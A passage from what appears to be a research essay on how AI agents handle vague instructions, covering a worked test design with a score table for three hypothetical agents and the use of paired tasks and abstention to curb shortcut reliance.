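Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on only 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks, and it then matched the best model on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not help, so the model apparently needed practice at choosing between two possible tasks. But these models are now old, each choice had only two options, and further examples showed which one was right. The experiment did not involve asking a user.

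For agents, this suggests varying how clear the instruction is as well as which goal it names. Suppose a designer writes 100 tasks for a context with a failing test. Fifty have clear instructions, 25 asking for a repair and 25 for an explanation. The other 50 have the vague instruction from the Bayesian example, and the user wants a repair in 45 of them. The table shows how many tasks each of three agents would get right.

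| Agent | Clear instructions (50) | Vague instructions (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repairs | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Goes by the wording alone, so explains when the instruction is vague | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Follows clear instructions and uses context for vague ones | 50 | 45 | 95 |

The test needs both clear and vague instructions. An agent that ignores context would score as well on clear instructions as one that uses context sensibly. Vague instructions expose that difference, but if the test had only those, an agent that always uses context to repair its instruction would do as well as one that reads the instruction. Goals should be balanced across the clear cases, and in the vague cases they should be as common as they are among real users.

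The designer also needs tasks in which asking is the best response, with a simulated user to answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model that must always give an answer has "nothing to lose" by relying on a shortcut when it is unsure. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism, and it labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. They suggest that letting models abstain or ask could make them rely less on shortcuts, but they did not test this.

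Rewarding an agent for asking questions could produce one that asks all the time. Paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain* would discourage this, because one task in each pair gives the agent everything it needs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues generate such pairs automatically, so a designer could adapt their method to produce training data.

The same variation would make a useful test. An experimenter could keep the context and the unusual goal fixed while making the instruction gradually clearer. An agent with a context shortcut would never switch to the unusual goal, while an agent that infers its goal would switch at some point, perhaps after asking a question. How clear the instruction had to be before it switched would show how much weight it gives to context.
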